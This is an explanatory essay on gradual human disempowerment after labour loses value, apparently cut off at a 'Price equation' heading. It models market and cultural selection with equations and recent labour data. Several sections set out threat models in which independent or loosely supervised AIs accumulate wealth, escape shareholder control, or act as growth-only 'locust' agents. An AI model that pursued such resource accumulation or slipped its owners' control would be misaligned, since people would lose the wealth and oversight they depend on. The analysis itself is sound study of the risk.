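# Cultural evolution and market competition as threats to human influence after human labour loses its value

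## When an economy no longer needs people's work

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose their influence over the world, without a coup or a machine rebellion, because the institutions that serve them no longer depend on them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea as an alternative to the scenarios that dominate writing on AI risk, in which an AI system suddenly seizes control. In its account, firms, governments and audiences switch to machines wherever machines do a job better or more cheaply, and those that hold out lose ground to those that switch. Human influence declines as a by-product, even without a sudden jump in AI ability. By October 2026 the idea had reached general news, with one researcher calling it "a civilization-scale problem" in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

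Two processes could reduce people's influence in a post-labour economy, one in which machines can do almost all paid work more cheaply than people can. Under market selection, those who earn and reinvest more come to own a growing share of wealth, whatever they want it for. Under cultural selection, some cultural variants (beliefs, practices, values or works that others can copy) spread at the expense of the rest, either because they are copied more often or because their holders prosper. Both processes are as old as markets and cultures, but a post-labour economy would be a new setting for them.

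The labour share, the part of national income paid for work, is the usual measure of how close an economy is to that condition. The rest goes to property owners as profits, dividends, rents and interest. In a post-labour economy, the labour share would fall towards zero, and anyone who lived comfortably would be a rentier, someone who lives on income from property or transfers rather than work.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but control a shrinking share of resources and decisions, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure even their basic needs. If a household's income doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold, the household can buy twice as much as before, but its share of all spending falls to a fiftieth of what it was. Such a loss is easy to miss because the ordinary signs of prosperity all improve.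 Relative disempowerment can also become absolute. Land, energy and raw materials are limited, so richer bidders, human or artificial, may price the household out of them, even while entertainment and machine advice cost almost nothing.

### Why wages could stop supporting people

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has published an argument that this pattern could break. The argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as technology that can stand in for human workers in every task, including physical tasks and any new ones that arise later. It starts from a textbook production function:

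$$Y = A L^a K^b$$

Here $Y$ is total output, $L$ is labour, $K$ is capital such as factories and roads, and $A$ is the level of technology. The exponents $a$ and $b$ are positive and add up to at most 1. In a competitive market an employer pays a worker what one more worker adds to output, so the wage is

$$w = \frac{\partial Y}{\partial L} = a A L^{a-1} K^b$$

Because $a$ is below 1, the exponent on $L$ is negative, so extra workers lower the wage if nothing else changes. An AGI counts as an extra worker. If $a$ is 0.6, for example, and the supply of labour rises tenfold while capital and technology stay the same, the wage falls to about 40% of its old level. Epoch AI thinks labour could well grow faster than capital for a time, since the world's stock of computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would take a huge amount of planning and permitting.

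Epoch AI itself treats this version as too crude. AGIs would also build factories and do research, so $K$ and $A$ would grow too, and if $a + b = 1$ and capital keeps pace with labour, the wage does not fall at all. The fuller argument therefore adds an input that investment cannot increase, such as land, $W$:

$$Y = A L^a K^b W^c, \qquad a + b + c = 1$$

If labour and capital both grow by a factor $s$ while land stays fixed, the wage changes by a factor of $s^{-c}$. With $c = 0.1$, a thousandfold expansion of labour and capital halves the wage, unless technology doubles over the same period. Wages rise only if technology improves fast enough to outweigh this effect. For thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution, technology improved too slowly, and growing populations kept wages near subsistence, the least a person needs to stay alive. Since then, technology has improved fast enough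 for wages to rise.

Technological progress might continue to outweigh the effect of scarcity on wages for many years after AGI arrives, and Epoch AI leans towards this view for the short run. The pessimistic long-run view assumes that some essential inputs stay scarce and that technology has physical limits. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about $10^{129}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, scarcity determines wages. In a purely human economy, wages have a floor because workers who earn less than subsistence die, labour becomes scarcer and pay recovers. With AGI, the floor becomes the cost of running a machine, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person.

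Epoch AI puts the chance that wages crash below subsistence at roughly one in three by 2045, and at two in three within a century. These odds are a personal judgement, not calculated from the equations. They cover only wages, and people could still live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity. Kulveit and colleagues sketch a simplified model in which wages first rise, because the remaining human tasks become more valuable, and then collapse before the last task is automated. If that is right, rising pay would be poor evidence that workers are safe.

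Economists usually reply that comparative advantage means there will always be work for people. Even if machines are better at everything, both sides gain when people specialise in whatever they are least bad at. Epoch AI accepts the principle but denies that it protects wages. If a machine costs a dollar an hour to run and does in that hour what takes a person fifty hours, no employer who can get enough machines will pay the person more than two cents an hour, even though the person still has a job. Wages hold up better while machines are scarce, because each machine then has something far more valuable to do, its hourly price is high, and people keep decent pay for the tasks machines leave alone. Comparative advantage may therefore protect wages for a while, and how long depends on how fast the supply of machines grows.

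The argument applies less easily to work that customers specifically want a human to do. A congregation may want a human priest and a crowd may want human athletes, and no machine could substitute for them, however capable. AGI as Epoch AI defines it would then never be fully achieved. If buyers spent a tenth of all income on such work, the labour share could not fall below about a tenth. That floor would be low by present standards, and it would depend on the tastes of whoever held the money. The buyers would mostly be rentiers, and firms or AI systems that came to control wealth might spend nothing on such work. Wages could therefore remain a source of income for some people but stop being the main source for most.

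### The influence people have because others need them

Kulveit and colleagues report that consumer spending makes up around 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP) and that the labour share has stayed at around 60% for over a century. People are therefore both the main buyers and the main suppliers in the economy, and they pay for what they buy with what they earn from work. A customer can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas want wages, and because the customer has earned some too.

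Their general argument consists of six claims:

1. Governments, economies and other large systems shape the future, and at present they broadly produce outcomes that people want, though nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. Two things keep them that way: deliberate human acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
3. As that reliance shrinks, people lose influence of both kinds, and outcomes may drift away from what they want.
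4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one spreads. Economic power can buy policy, for example, and policy can create more economic power.
6. If the systems drift far enough, and especially if they drift together, people become unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and in the end perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

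The second claim depends mostly on a distinction between explicit and implicit influence. Explicit influence is what people exert on purpose, through votes, boycotts, strikes, donations and purchases that reflect their values. Implicit influence is what they have merely because others need them, whether or not anyone intends it. An employer has to offer conditions that somebody will accept. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has to keep most of them alive and fairly cooperative. A set of beliefs that ruined its believers used to disappear along with them. Implicit influence also limits how badly things can go, since even murderous regimes have relied on people and have eventually failed when they could not meet basic needs.

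Explicit influence depends on implicit influence more than it seems to. A strike works only if the employer cannot replace the strikers, and a boycott only if the boycotters have money to withhold. The vote is the most robust of these because it does not depend on anyone's usefulness, but it operates through a state whose officials also respond to those who fund and staff it.

Even if people saw this coming, individual firms would find it hard to refuse, because a company that insists on human oversight competes with companies that do not. Kulveit and colleagues add two pressures that could speed up automation. Governments tax and regulate human labour heavily but machine labour hardly at all, which encourages firms to choose machines. Workers also stop learning a skill once they expect it to lose its value, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire and another reason to automate.

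The first premise, that institutions serve people fairly well today, is the most open to attack. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate it with examples but do not measure it. They add in a footnote that they do not mean these systems are just or satisfy people in every instance, only that they have "some degree of alignment", where alignment is how far a system satisfies what people want. Critics object that institutions may already serve people badly. A study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page of 1,779 policy questions in the United States between 1981 and 2002 supports this objection. It found that when a majority of citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost.

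If the critics are right that voters seldom get their way, voters are badly placed to notice and reverse a further loss of influence, which makes the danger greater. But they also have little explicit influence to lose, which makes it smaller, and some of what looks like disempowerment by machines would be an older condition continuing. The critics' view doesn't undermine the claim about dependence, because a government that needs its citizens' work may still school them and keep them healthy even if it ignores their opinions.

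### Where things stand in late 2026

The United States economy still needs people's work. Unemployment there was 4% in November 2026, although employers shed 6,000 jobs when economists had expected a gain of 86,000, according to Inquisitr's *US economy loses 6,000 jobs in November as unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). The rate makes the labour market look slightly stronger than it was, because it fell from 4.1% in a month when the labour force shrank by 178,000, but it is still far from mass unemployment.

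Layoffs that employers blame on AI are rising from a small base. Employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November, according to a count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They attributed 20,992 of these to AI, more than sixteen times the October figure, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). From January to November, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, which was 21% of all announced cuts but equal to fewer than one in a thousand of the roughly 160 million jobs on American payrolls. Total cuts over those eleven months were 41% lower than a year earlier (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). The count also relies on employers' stated reasons, and a company may prefer to credit new technology than to admit to weak sales. In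 October, Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported that labour data did not support the employers' account.

The American labour share has fallen further and can no longer be called "remarkably stable". The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put it at 52.7% for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It was 63.9% in the first quarter of 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. Another official measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, was 49.6%, and Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) forecast that 2026 would be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. These measures count different things, so their levels cannot be compared directly with the 60% that Kulveit and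 colleagues cite, but the decline is clear.

AI explains little of that fall so far. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) dates the decline from the 1980s, and globalisation, gig work and weaker unions are other possible causes. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, that the productivity gains behind the latest record largely predate the AI boom. He also saw no reason why the share should stop at 50%. Some researchers think AI is already squeezing pay, according to Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). Even if they are right, Americans are working about as many hours as before. In the third quarter, hours were flat while output grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, and hourly pay after inflation was 0.7% higher than a year earlier. Workers are getting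 a smaller share of a larger output, which resembles a mild case of relative disempowerment. The post-labour economy is still a forecast.

### What history can be asked

Kulveit and colleagues remark that implicit influence is hard to appreciate because nobody has seen its absence. That is true for humanity as a whole, but some smaller groups have come closer to experiencing it. Japan stopped needing its samurai as warriors, handloom weavers competed with power looms, and citizens of some oil states live under governments that can do without their taxes. Other groups remained useful but lost their land or their language to a faster-growing society around them. None of these cases is equivalent to full automation, since in each of them other people took over what the group lost. But they do show what happens to a group's wealth, standing and culture after it loses bargaining power, and how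 quickly.

Two measures make such different histories comparable. The first is the halving time, the number of years in which a group's share of land, wealth, office or speakers fell to half. Where the records miss the halfway point, a steady rate of decline gives an estimate: if a share falls from $s_0$ to $s_1$ in $T$ years, the halving time is

$$h = T \, \frac{\ln 2}{\ln (s_0/s_1)}$$

The American labour share fell from 63.9% to 52.7% in 26.5 years. At that proportional rate, it would halve in about 95 years. This is slow, and a useful comparison for what happened to landowners, warriors and weavers.

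The other measure is reversibility, meaning how much of its loss a group later regained, how long that took and by what means. Losses can rank very differently on reversibility than on speed, since a group may recover from a sudden loss within a generation but never from a slow one.

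## How market competition shifts wealth towards those who reinvest most

Market selection works through differences in how fast owners' wealth grows, which compound over decades. People who fall behind in a wage economy can earn, save and start again, but once labour has lost its value, their future wealth depends almost entirely on what they already own, what it earns and how much they spend.

### The share equation

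Suppose two groups own everything. People hold a share $h$ of all wealth, and the remaining $1-h$ belongs to other owners, such as independent AI systems or companies that no person effectively controls. People earn an annual return $r_p$ and consume a fraction $c_p$ of their wealth each year, so their wealth grows at the rate $r_p - c_p$. The other owners' wealth grows at $r_o - c_o$. The ratio of the two fortunes, $h/(1-h)$, then changes at the difference between these rates:

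$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{h}{1-h} = (r_p - r_o) - (c_p - c_o)$$

QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* divides the gap between two investors' rates of wealth growth in the same way, into a difference in returns and a difference in consumption relative to wealth. The economy's overall growth cancels out of this comparison. Taxes, gifts and theft would add further terms.

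If the other owners' wealth grows faster by a constant $\delta$ a year, the ratio shrinks exponentially:

$$\frac{h_t}{1-h_t} = \frac{h_0}{1-h_0}\,e^{-\delta t}$$

Suppose people start with 95% of all wealth, 19 times as much as the other owners. Both groups earn the same return, but the share of their wealth that people consume each year is three percentage points higher. The two groups then hold equal wealth after $\ln 19 / 0.03$, or about 98 years. If the other owners also earn ten percentage points more on their investments, the gap in growth rates is 13 points and the time falls to about 23 years. People's share halves, to 47.5%, slightly later, after about 101 years in the first case and 23.4 in the second.

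The decline starts slowly. With a gap of three percentage points, people still own 81% after fifty years, but less than 5% after two hundred. People would not feel poor during this decline either. Suppose everyone earns 5% a year on their wealth, and people consume 4% of theirs while the other owners consume 1%. People's wealth then still grows by 1% a year, and when they lose their majority they are more than two and a half times as rich as at the start.

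The example assumes that people's spending keeps pace with their wealth. If spending grows more slowly than wealth, the fraction they consume shrinks, and the decline can stop. Let both groups earn the return $r$, let the other owners consume nothing at all, and let people begin by consuming a fraction $c_0$ of their wealth and then raise their spending at a rate $g$, which is lower than $r$. The ratio of the two fortunes then settles at

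$$1 - \frac{c_0}{r-g}$$

times its starting value. With a 5% return, initial consumption of 3% and spending growth of 1% a year, that is a quarter. The ratio falls from 19 to 4.75 and stays there, so people keep 83% of all wealth for good, while their spending doubles every seventy years. If their spending grows by 3% a year instead, the expression is negative, which means that they run through their whole fortune, in this case after about 55 years. The threshold lies at 2%. A modest difference in habits therefore separates a permanent majority from ruin.

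Some evidence suggests that people would stay on the safe side of that threshold. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) points out that the rich have historically saved more than the poor, so very rich people might find it easy to consume a shrinking fraction of their wealth. But people do not fully control how much they must spend, because richer rivals could bid up the cost of living as fast as their own wealth grows. Thrift also does not close a gap in returns. If people consumed no more than the other owners but earned ten percentage points less a year, their share of wealth would still fall from 95% to one half in about 29 years.

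### Patience, accurate beliefs and survival

In economic theory, the best-known result on which traders keep their wealth in the long run comes from *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006). The paper studies complete markets, in which traders can buy a claim that pays out in any possible future event, much as if insurance existed against everything. In such a market, whether traders survive depends only on how patient they are and how accurate their beliefs are, regardless of their appetite for risk.

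A companion paper, Blume and Easley's *The Market Organism* (2006), combines the two features in a survival index. In each period one of several events happens, and event $s$ has the true probability $\rho_s$. Trader $i$ believes the probability is $\rho^i_s$. The trader also has a discount factor $\beta_i$, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next period counts compared with this one. The index is

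$$s_i = \ln \beta_i - \sum_s \rho_s \ln \frac{\rho_s}{\rho^i_s}$$

The sum is zero when the trader's beliefs are correct and grows as they become less accurate. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning that their consumption falls towards zero.

Greater patience can outweigh less accurate beliefs. Suppose two traders bet on a fair coin. The first knows that it is fair and has a discount factor of 0.96. The second wrongly thinks that heads comes up 60% of the time but has a discount factor of 0.99. The second trader's error lowers the growth of their wealth relative to the first's by about 2 percentage points a period, but their extra patience raises it by about 3. Their indices are −0.041 for the first trader and −0.030 for the second, so the second eventually holds almost all the wealth.

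The index is closely related to the share equation. In the simplest case that Blume and Easley work through, a trader consumes a fraction $1-\beta$ of their wealth in every period and invests the rest according to their beliefs. Patience then sets the consumption term and accuracy sets the return term. Impatient traders lose their share because they keep selling claims on the future in exchange for consumption now. They prefer each of these trades, but their heirs have no say in them.

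The result depends on strong assumptions: traders live forever, always keep their contracts, and never treat a possible event as impossible, and total resources stay below some ceiling. Blume and Easley warn that their conclusion may fail if resources grow too fast, so it may not apply to a post-labour economy, which most forecasts expect to grow very fast.

*Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) shows that when traders differ only in their beliefs, whether markets eliminate the worse forecasters can depend on relative risk aversion, which is how strongly a trader dislikes risking a given percentage of consumption. If it stays within bounds however rich the trader becomes, markets eliminate the worse forecasters even in a growing economy. If neither the economy's resources nor risk aversion is bounded, worse forecasters can survive. The elimination result holds under the standard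 textbook assumption of constant relative risk aversion, but it can fail for preferences arbitrarily close to that assumption.

Blume and Easley found that when markets are incomplete, attitudes to risk can affect which traders survive, and the market can fail to select for accurate beliefs. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) studied a growing economy and found that selection against wrong beliefs is "excessively slow", while even slight differences in preferences can let an irrational investor dominate. Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, separated people's dislike of risk from their willingness to postpone consumption, which the older models treat as a single trait. In this model, traders with less accurate beliefs can coexist with better-informed ones or even take over. For instance, an optimist holds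 more risky assets and so collects more of the reward for bearing risk, and may also save more because saving looks so profitable.

Anything that makes an owner save or earn more raises that owner's share of wealth, whether it is wisdom, patience or a mistaken belief that happens to be profitable. This holds more reliably than the idea that markets reward whoever understands the world best, which is fairly fragile. For people competing with AI investors, the worry is less that they would be foolish than that they would want to spend their money on living.

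### Why today's owners may not own tomorrow's economy

The AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued that if people entered a post-labour economy owning all the capital, they would probably lose most of it, even without violence or a change in the law. His historical model is the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital when the Industrial Revolution began. Four of his five reasons concern returns rather than consumption.

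The kinds of capital that matter may change. Before industrialisation, capital was mostly farmland, but the highest returns later came from factories and railways, which hardly existed when industrialisation began. If this happens again, the assets a family owns now may not be the ones that earn the highest returns. Trammell and Patel give the example of the poorer half of Americans, who hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes. A cheap house contributes nothing to making robots, computers or energy.

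An index fund, which holds shares in every company on some list, would miss much of the growth during an economic revolution, because the lists consist mainly of established companies and much of the growth goes to new ones. Nobody can buy shares in every start-up, and the fastest-growing ones may need little outside money anyway, which leaves most of the gains with the founders. Trammell and Patel report that the share of American corporate capital in private firms has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. The computer scientist David Duvenaud observed that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even if they had AI advisers. He suggested that this was an unplanned result of consumer protection law and rules that discourage companies from going public.

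Millidge's third reason is value leakage, the part of the income from an owner's capital that goes to someone else. A landlord who knew exactly what a field would yield could charge a tenant nearly all the surplus as rent, but landlords had little idea what a factory on the same land would earn, so industrialists kept much of the profit. To leave nothing for independent AIs, human owners would have to know what every deal was worth to the other side. In a fast-changing economy, they would usually know less than the AIs.

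Leakage compounds over successive rounds of investment. If 1% goes to newcomers in each round, they bring their own capital to the next, and the original owners' share keeps shrinking. Millidge thinks faster growth speeds up this dilution because the rounds come faster.

His last reason is about control. Shareholders rarely run the companies they own. They spread their money over many firms and know much less about each one than its managers do. AI managers who work faster and understand the business better would widen that gap. The share equation does not measure this loss of control. People could legally own 95% of everything and decide almost nothing, so the practical point of no return might come long before the shares changed hands.

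How fast the original owners' share of wealth shrinks depends heavily on whether newcomers take part of everything they own or only part of their gains. If the owners keep 99% of their share in every round, it halves in $\ln 0.5/\ln 0.99$, or about 69 rounds. An annual fee of 1% on everything they own would therefore halve their share in about 69 years. If newcomers take only 1% of the owners' gains, the loss is far slower. Total wealth grows at the rate $r$ and the original owners' wealth at $0.99r$, so their share halves once for every hundred doublings of the economy. That would multiply the economy by about $10^{30}$, which is more growth than anyone has reason to expect, so losing 1% of gains would hardly matter. Losing 50% of gains would halve the share every two doublings, and Millidge guesses that incumbents in past revolutions kept less than half the value. His conclusion depends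 much more on this guess, for which he offers no measurement, than on the mathematics of compounding.

The claim that competition will shift wealth away from people also rests on an unstated assumption about who receives the gains that investors lose. If those gains go to a human founder or manager, the human share of wealth stays the same, as it did when industrialists overtook aristocrats. People as a whole lose ground only if some owner is non-human or holds wealth on behalf of no human. Existing law does not let AI systems own anything, though legislation could change that. Even without legislation, wealth could in practice stop belonging to people if companies run by AIs accumulated assets that their nominal shareholders could not direct, or if endowments kept following instructions that no living person cared about. Trammell and Patel expect foundations and charitable trusts that spend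 slowly to gain an ever larger share of income, and a trust with AI trustees could come quite close to being a non-human owner.

Millidge sees little direct commercial reason to create AIs that work for nobody. He expects them to come from mistakes, malice, or a gradual increase in autonomy as firms find that supervision slows work down. The gradual route seems the most plausible, because an assistant that can pursue a goal for years without instructions is worth more than one that can't. But much of his case assumes that human owners face strangers who know more than they do. If people could build equally capable AI agents that faithfully served them, those agents would find the new assets, negotiate the deals and monitor the managers, which would prevent most of the loss of wealth by human owners.

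### The argument that shares would freeze

Rudolf Laine, who writes the blog No Set Gauge, expects almost the opposite of Millidge. He thinks the main danger is that people's positions stop changing. Newcomers can overtake the rich today because talent is hard to buy. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and Blue Origin had much more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX is far ahead. Talented people are rare, hard to recognise and often unwilling to work for whoever pays most. AI removes all three obstacles, since anyone who can pay for the computers can run another copy of the best available researcher or entrepreneur. Money then buys results directly, and people who start without it can no longer catch up.

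Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* that if everyone has roughly equally good AI investment advice, everyone will earn the same return. All fortunes will then grow at the same rate, and the distribution of wealth will stay about where it was when AI took over. Wealth could become very unequal in the years just before that, because some people would own shares in the right AI companies, and their descendants would then remain the richest indefinitely.

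Equal advice removes at most the first term of the share equation. Shares also depend on what people consume. In an example from Alexander's own reply, returns are a thousandfold in the first year and everybody gets a basic income of $50,000. Someone who invests half of it has $25 million a year later, while a neighbour who spends it all has only the next payment. Equal returns would therefore keep shares constant only among people who also save equally. The higher the returns, the larger the wealth gap created by a small early difference in saving.

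Alexander raises seven other doubts. Some are about whether there would be a meaningful economy, since AI might kill everyone or make property meaningless. He thinks it fairly likely that governments would tax large fortunes, because voters may be less tolerant of idle trillionaires when the economy no longer needs their enterprise. Large families would divide some fortunes, but he doubts this would matter much, because other rich people would have few heirs. Dividing a fortune among children also doesn't change the total share of wealth that humans hold.

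Laine and Millidge disagree mainly about who would own the software that replaces human founders. Successful founders today keep a large part of the gains because investors need them. If investors own the software, they get the whole return and the ranking of fortunes tends to stay fixed. If the software is independent, or has much more information than its owners, it keeps some of the return, which is the leak Millidge describes. Laine has also complained that readers reduce his essay to inequality between people, when he is at least as worried that states and companies would lose their reasons to care about people in general.

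### Ever-growing inequality, and its critics

Trammell, an economist, and Patel, who hosts a podcast, agree with Laine that newcomers would disappear, but they think shares would still change. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's argument in *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn more on their investments. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because tools needed workers. When the rich accumulated more tools, each tool earned less and workers' wages rose, which kept capital's share of income between 20% and 40% in rich countries for most of history. Once machines can operate the tools as well, more capital no longer lowers its own return or raises wages, so this limit on capital's share disappears.

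They list four conditions under which inequality would level off after full automation. Everyone would have to pay the same tax rate, suffer no sudden losses of wealth, save the same fraction and earn the same return. Even then, it might settle at a Gini coefficient of about 0.95, on a scale where 0 means equal incomes and 1 means that one person receives all the income. The highest figure recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Stock ownership in the United States is already about as concentrated as income would be in their scenario. The richest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded shares, and the poorer half own 1%.

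Trammell and Patel expect the last two conditions to fail. Some people will always save more than others. Rich investors also earn more, because they can pay for research into companies that ordinary savers have no access to. AI might narrow that gap by making firms easier to value or by pooling small savings cheaply, but they doubt AI would close it.

People who take the right amount of risk also gain an advantage. Investors who follow the Kelly rule maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, which maximises its long-run growth. Suppose an asset gains 60% or loses 50% each year with equal probability. It gains 5% on average, but a good year and a bad year together turn $100 into $80, so someone who puts everything into it every year will almost certainly be ruined. If they instead keep a sixth of their wealth in the asset and the rest in cash, their wealth will grow slowly, but at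 the highest long-run rate this asset allows. Trammell and Patel state that if everybody saves the same fraction and can buy the same assets, those who invest in roughly this way will eventually own nearly everything, with a probability that approaches certainty.

Trammell and Patel conclude that the future would belong to those who start richest, save most, invest closest to the Kelly rule and bind their heirs to do the same. A family that squandered its fortune could never earn it back. Poor countries would also be stuck. They have grown quickly by importing equipment for under-used workers, which stops helping when the workers add nothing. Trammell and Patel see a global, steeply progressive tax on capital as nearly the only way to prevent this. The economist Brian Albrecht examines that claim in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026).

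Other critics attack the essay's assumptions. *Dos Capital*, a reply from the same week, accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises ("This is basic math") but lists premises that Trammell and Patel leave unstated: people remain the main holders of capital, they make sensible decisions in a world run by minds that outmatch theirs, and AIs respect human property claims forever, on any scale, up to entire galaxies. The reply quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares a legal title held against a superintelligence to a claim of ownership in crayon on an index card, and Oliver Habryka, who points out that property has not survived comparable upheavals.

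The same reply presents AI property rights as a dilemma. If AIs cannot own anything, they will struggle to trade and do business. If they can, they will be the best investors in the world, competing for themselves, and will end up with nearly all the capital even if nobody takes anything from people by force. Jan Kulveit, the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, also expects the human share to fall towards zero.

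*Dos Capital* also asks why a healthy person with a thousand times today's income should resent someone else owning a galaxy. That is a fair point about consumption, but wealth also pays for election campaigns, newspapers and armies, and *Dos Capital* concedes that people are often right to fear inequality because it leads to power. Trammell and Patel in effect set $h$ to 1 and study how people divide it among themselves, while Millidge and Kulveit think $h$ itself will change. The two views are compatible, and if both are right, a few families would hold most of a shrinking human share.

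### Could competing AIs save anything?

This argument assumes that independent AIs would have money left over to invest. In an online discussion with Duvenaud, one participant disputed this, arguing that AIs would compete with one another until they earned only enough to rent the computers they run on. With nothing left to save, they could never build up capital or have much influence as customers.

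Duvenaud replied that by the same logic no company could ever grow, because competition would push its revenue down to its costs. But some companies earn more than they spend, invest the difference, and gain lasting advantages from their size or networks of users. Some AIs would do the same. An AI inside a successful firm could also copy itself quickly to take advantage of its position.

The objection has merit for ordinary AI workers. When anyone can start another copy for the price of the computing power, no copy can charge much more than that price. The money goes to whoever owns the computers, and as long as those owners are people, competition among AIs makes people richer.

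But a few exceptional AIs could be enough for selection to work, whatever the average AI can do. An AI that began with one millionth of all wealth, and whose wealth grew five percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, would own half of all wealth after about 276 years. With a lead of fifty percentage points, which is conceivable only in an economy that grows extremely fast, it would take about 28 years. The objection therefore has to hold for every independent AI over very long periods, including those that have patents or monopolies or are simply lucky. That seems unlikely unless law or ownership prevents AIs from keeping what they earn.

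### Locusts and the strategy-stealing assumption

As an extreme case of reinvestment, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines agents with "locust-like" values, who want only to grow and to use up resources as fast as possible. Unlike agents that gather resources for a further purpose, such as raising children or manufacturing paperclips, locusts always have zero consumption in the share equation.

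Carlsmith separates this problem from two more familiar ones. He thinks human labour will almost certainly become uncompetitive, but that this alone does not make human values uncompetitive. People could have capable AIs work for what they care about, just as a parent can hire a security guard without being good at fighting. He is also not mainly worried about wasteful races, such as an arms race that leaves both sides worse off. Everyone in such a race would prefer to stop, so better technology for making and keeping agreements might solve the problem. Locusts, however, want the race itself, so they would accept nothing in return for slowing down.

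The standard reply is the strategy-stealing assumption, that agents with good values can copy any strategy that makes their rivals successful. Carlsmith credits the idea to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happiness can gather resources in the same way as an AI that wants to fill it with paperclips, and the two need to differ only at the end, when they decide what to make.

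For saving, the assumption holds up better than one might expect. The earlier example already included other owners who consumed nothing, yet people who spent more every year still kept 83% of all wealth because their spending grew more slowly than their fortune. They could keep consuming without losing to those owners, provided they earned the same returns and held on to what they owned.

Copying can fail on either of those two requirements. A locust might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, and nobody who wanted to use the galaxy for something else could do the same. A rival that is willing to lie and steal has options that an honest agent rejects. The most productive way to run an economy might involve great suffering, which would deter only those who care about suffering. People also have fragile bodies to protect, while their competitors may have no comparable weakness.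 Agents who don't care whether their successors share their values save the effort of ensuring it, and reckless agents save the time that others spend on reflection. Some values may also be easier to spread by persuasion.

How much these handicaps matter depends partly on facts that nobody knows, such as whether a small force can defend a distant star system against a large one. If it can, a slower civilisation could keep what it has. If attack is easier, it would have to arm against neighbours who enjoy building weapons. Carlsmith thinks the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways, though he is less sure that a world of locusts would be worthless. Locusts would have to be highly intelligent to win, and perhaps any mind that intelligent is conscious. The only remedy he sees is to stop such agents from arising or growing too powerful, which would take a degree of central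 control he also finds frightening.

Competition can favour locust-like behaviour long before any true locust exists. A firm already has an edge if it spends slightly less than its rivals on things other than growth, or if its managers, human or artificial, have come to value expansion for its own sake.

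## How cultural selection could stop favouring what is good for people

While market selection changes who owns the world's wealth, cultural selection changes what those owners want and what voters, officials and everybody else believe. People could therefore keep every share and vote and still lose their influence if the ideas that guided them came to serve something other than human lives.

### How cultures evolve

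Humans are weak, slow and poor at climbing, yet foragers settled most of the world's land environments, from the Arctic to the Australian deserts, long before anyone farmed. *Cultural Evolution* (Chudek, Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2015) begins with this puzzle. The usual answer in the field is that people copy one another, so a community can build up know-how that no single member could have invented.

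Sometimes no member of a group understands why its custom works. The researcher Guive Assadi gave an example in *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, an interview on the Hear This Idea podcast. A group of hunters in Canada used bones to divine where the caribou were. On one interpretation, the ritual worked because it randomised the hunters' choices, so the caribou could not learn which places to avoid. The custom could last without anyone knowing this, as long as hunters who followed the bones ate better than those who followed their hunches.

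Robert Boyd, an anthropologist, and Peter Richerson, an ecologist, turned this way of thinking into a mathematical theory in the 1980s. People hold different cultural variants and pass them on, but they don't copy at random. They prefer variants that seem useful or memorable, and they imitate successful people. They also tend to follow the majority. If a share $p$ of a community holds a variant, and $D$ measures how strongly people conform, the share changes in each round of copying by

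$$\Delta p = D\,p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

This is positive when $p$ is above one half and negative when it is below. With $D = 0.2$, if 60% of a village follows a custom, the share rises to about 61% in the next round. In a village where 40% follow the same custom, the share falls to about 39%. Conformity therefore makes people within a village more alike while preserving the differences between villages. Those differences allow group selection, in which the practices of successful communities spread because the communities grow, conquer others, attract migrants or are imitated.

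Boyd and Richerson argue that people benefit from copying others only if they accept most of what they see around them without checking it, and that people who do this will also pick up harmful cultural variants.

### The Price equation

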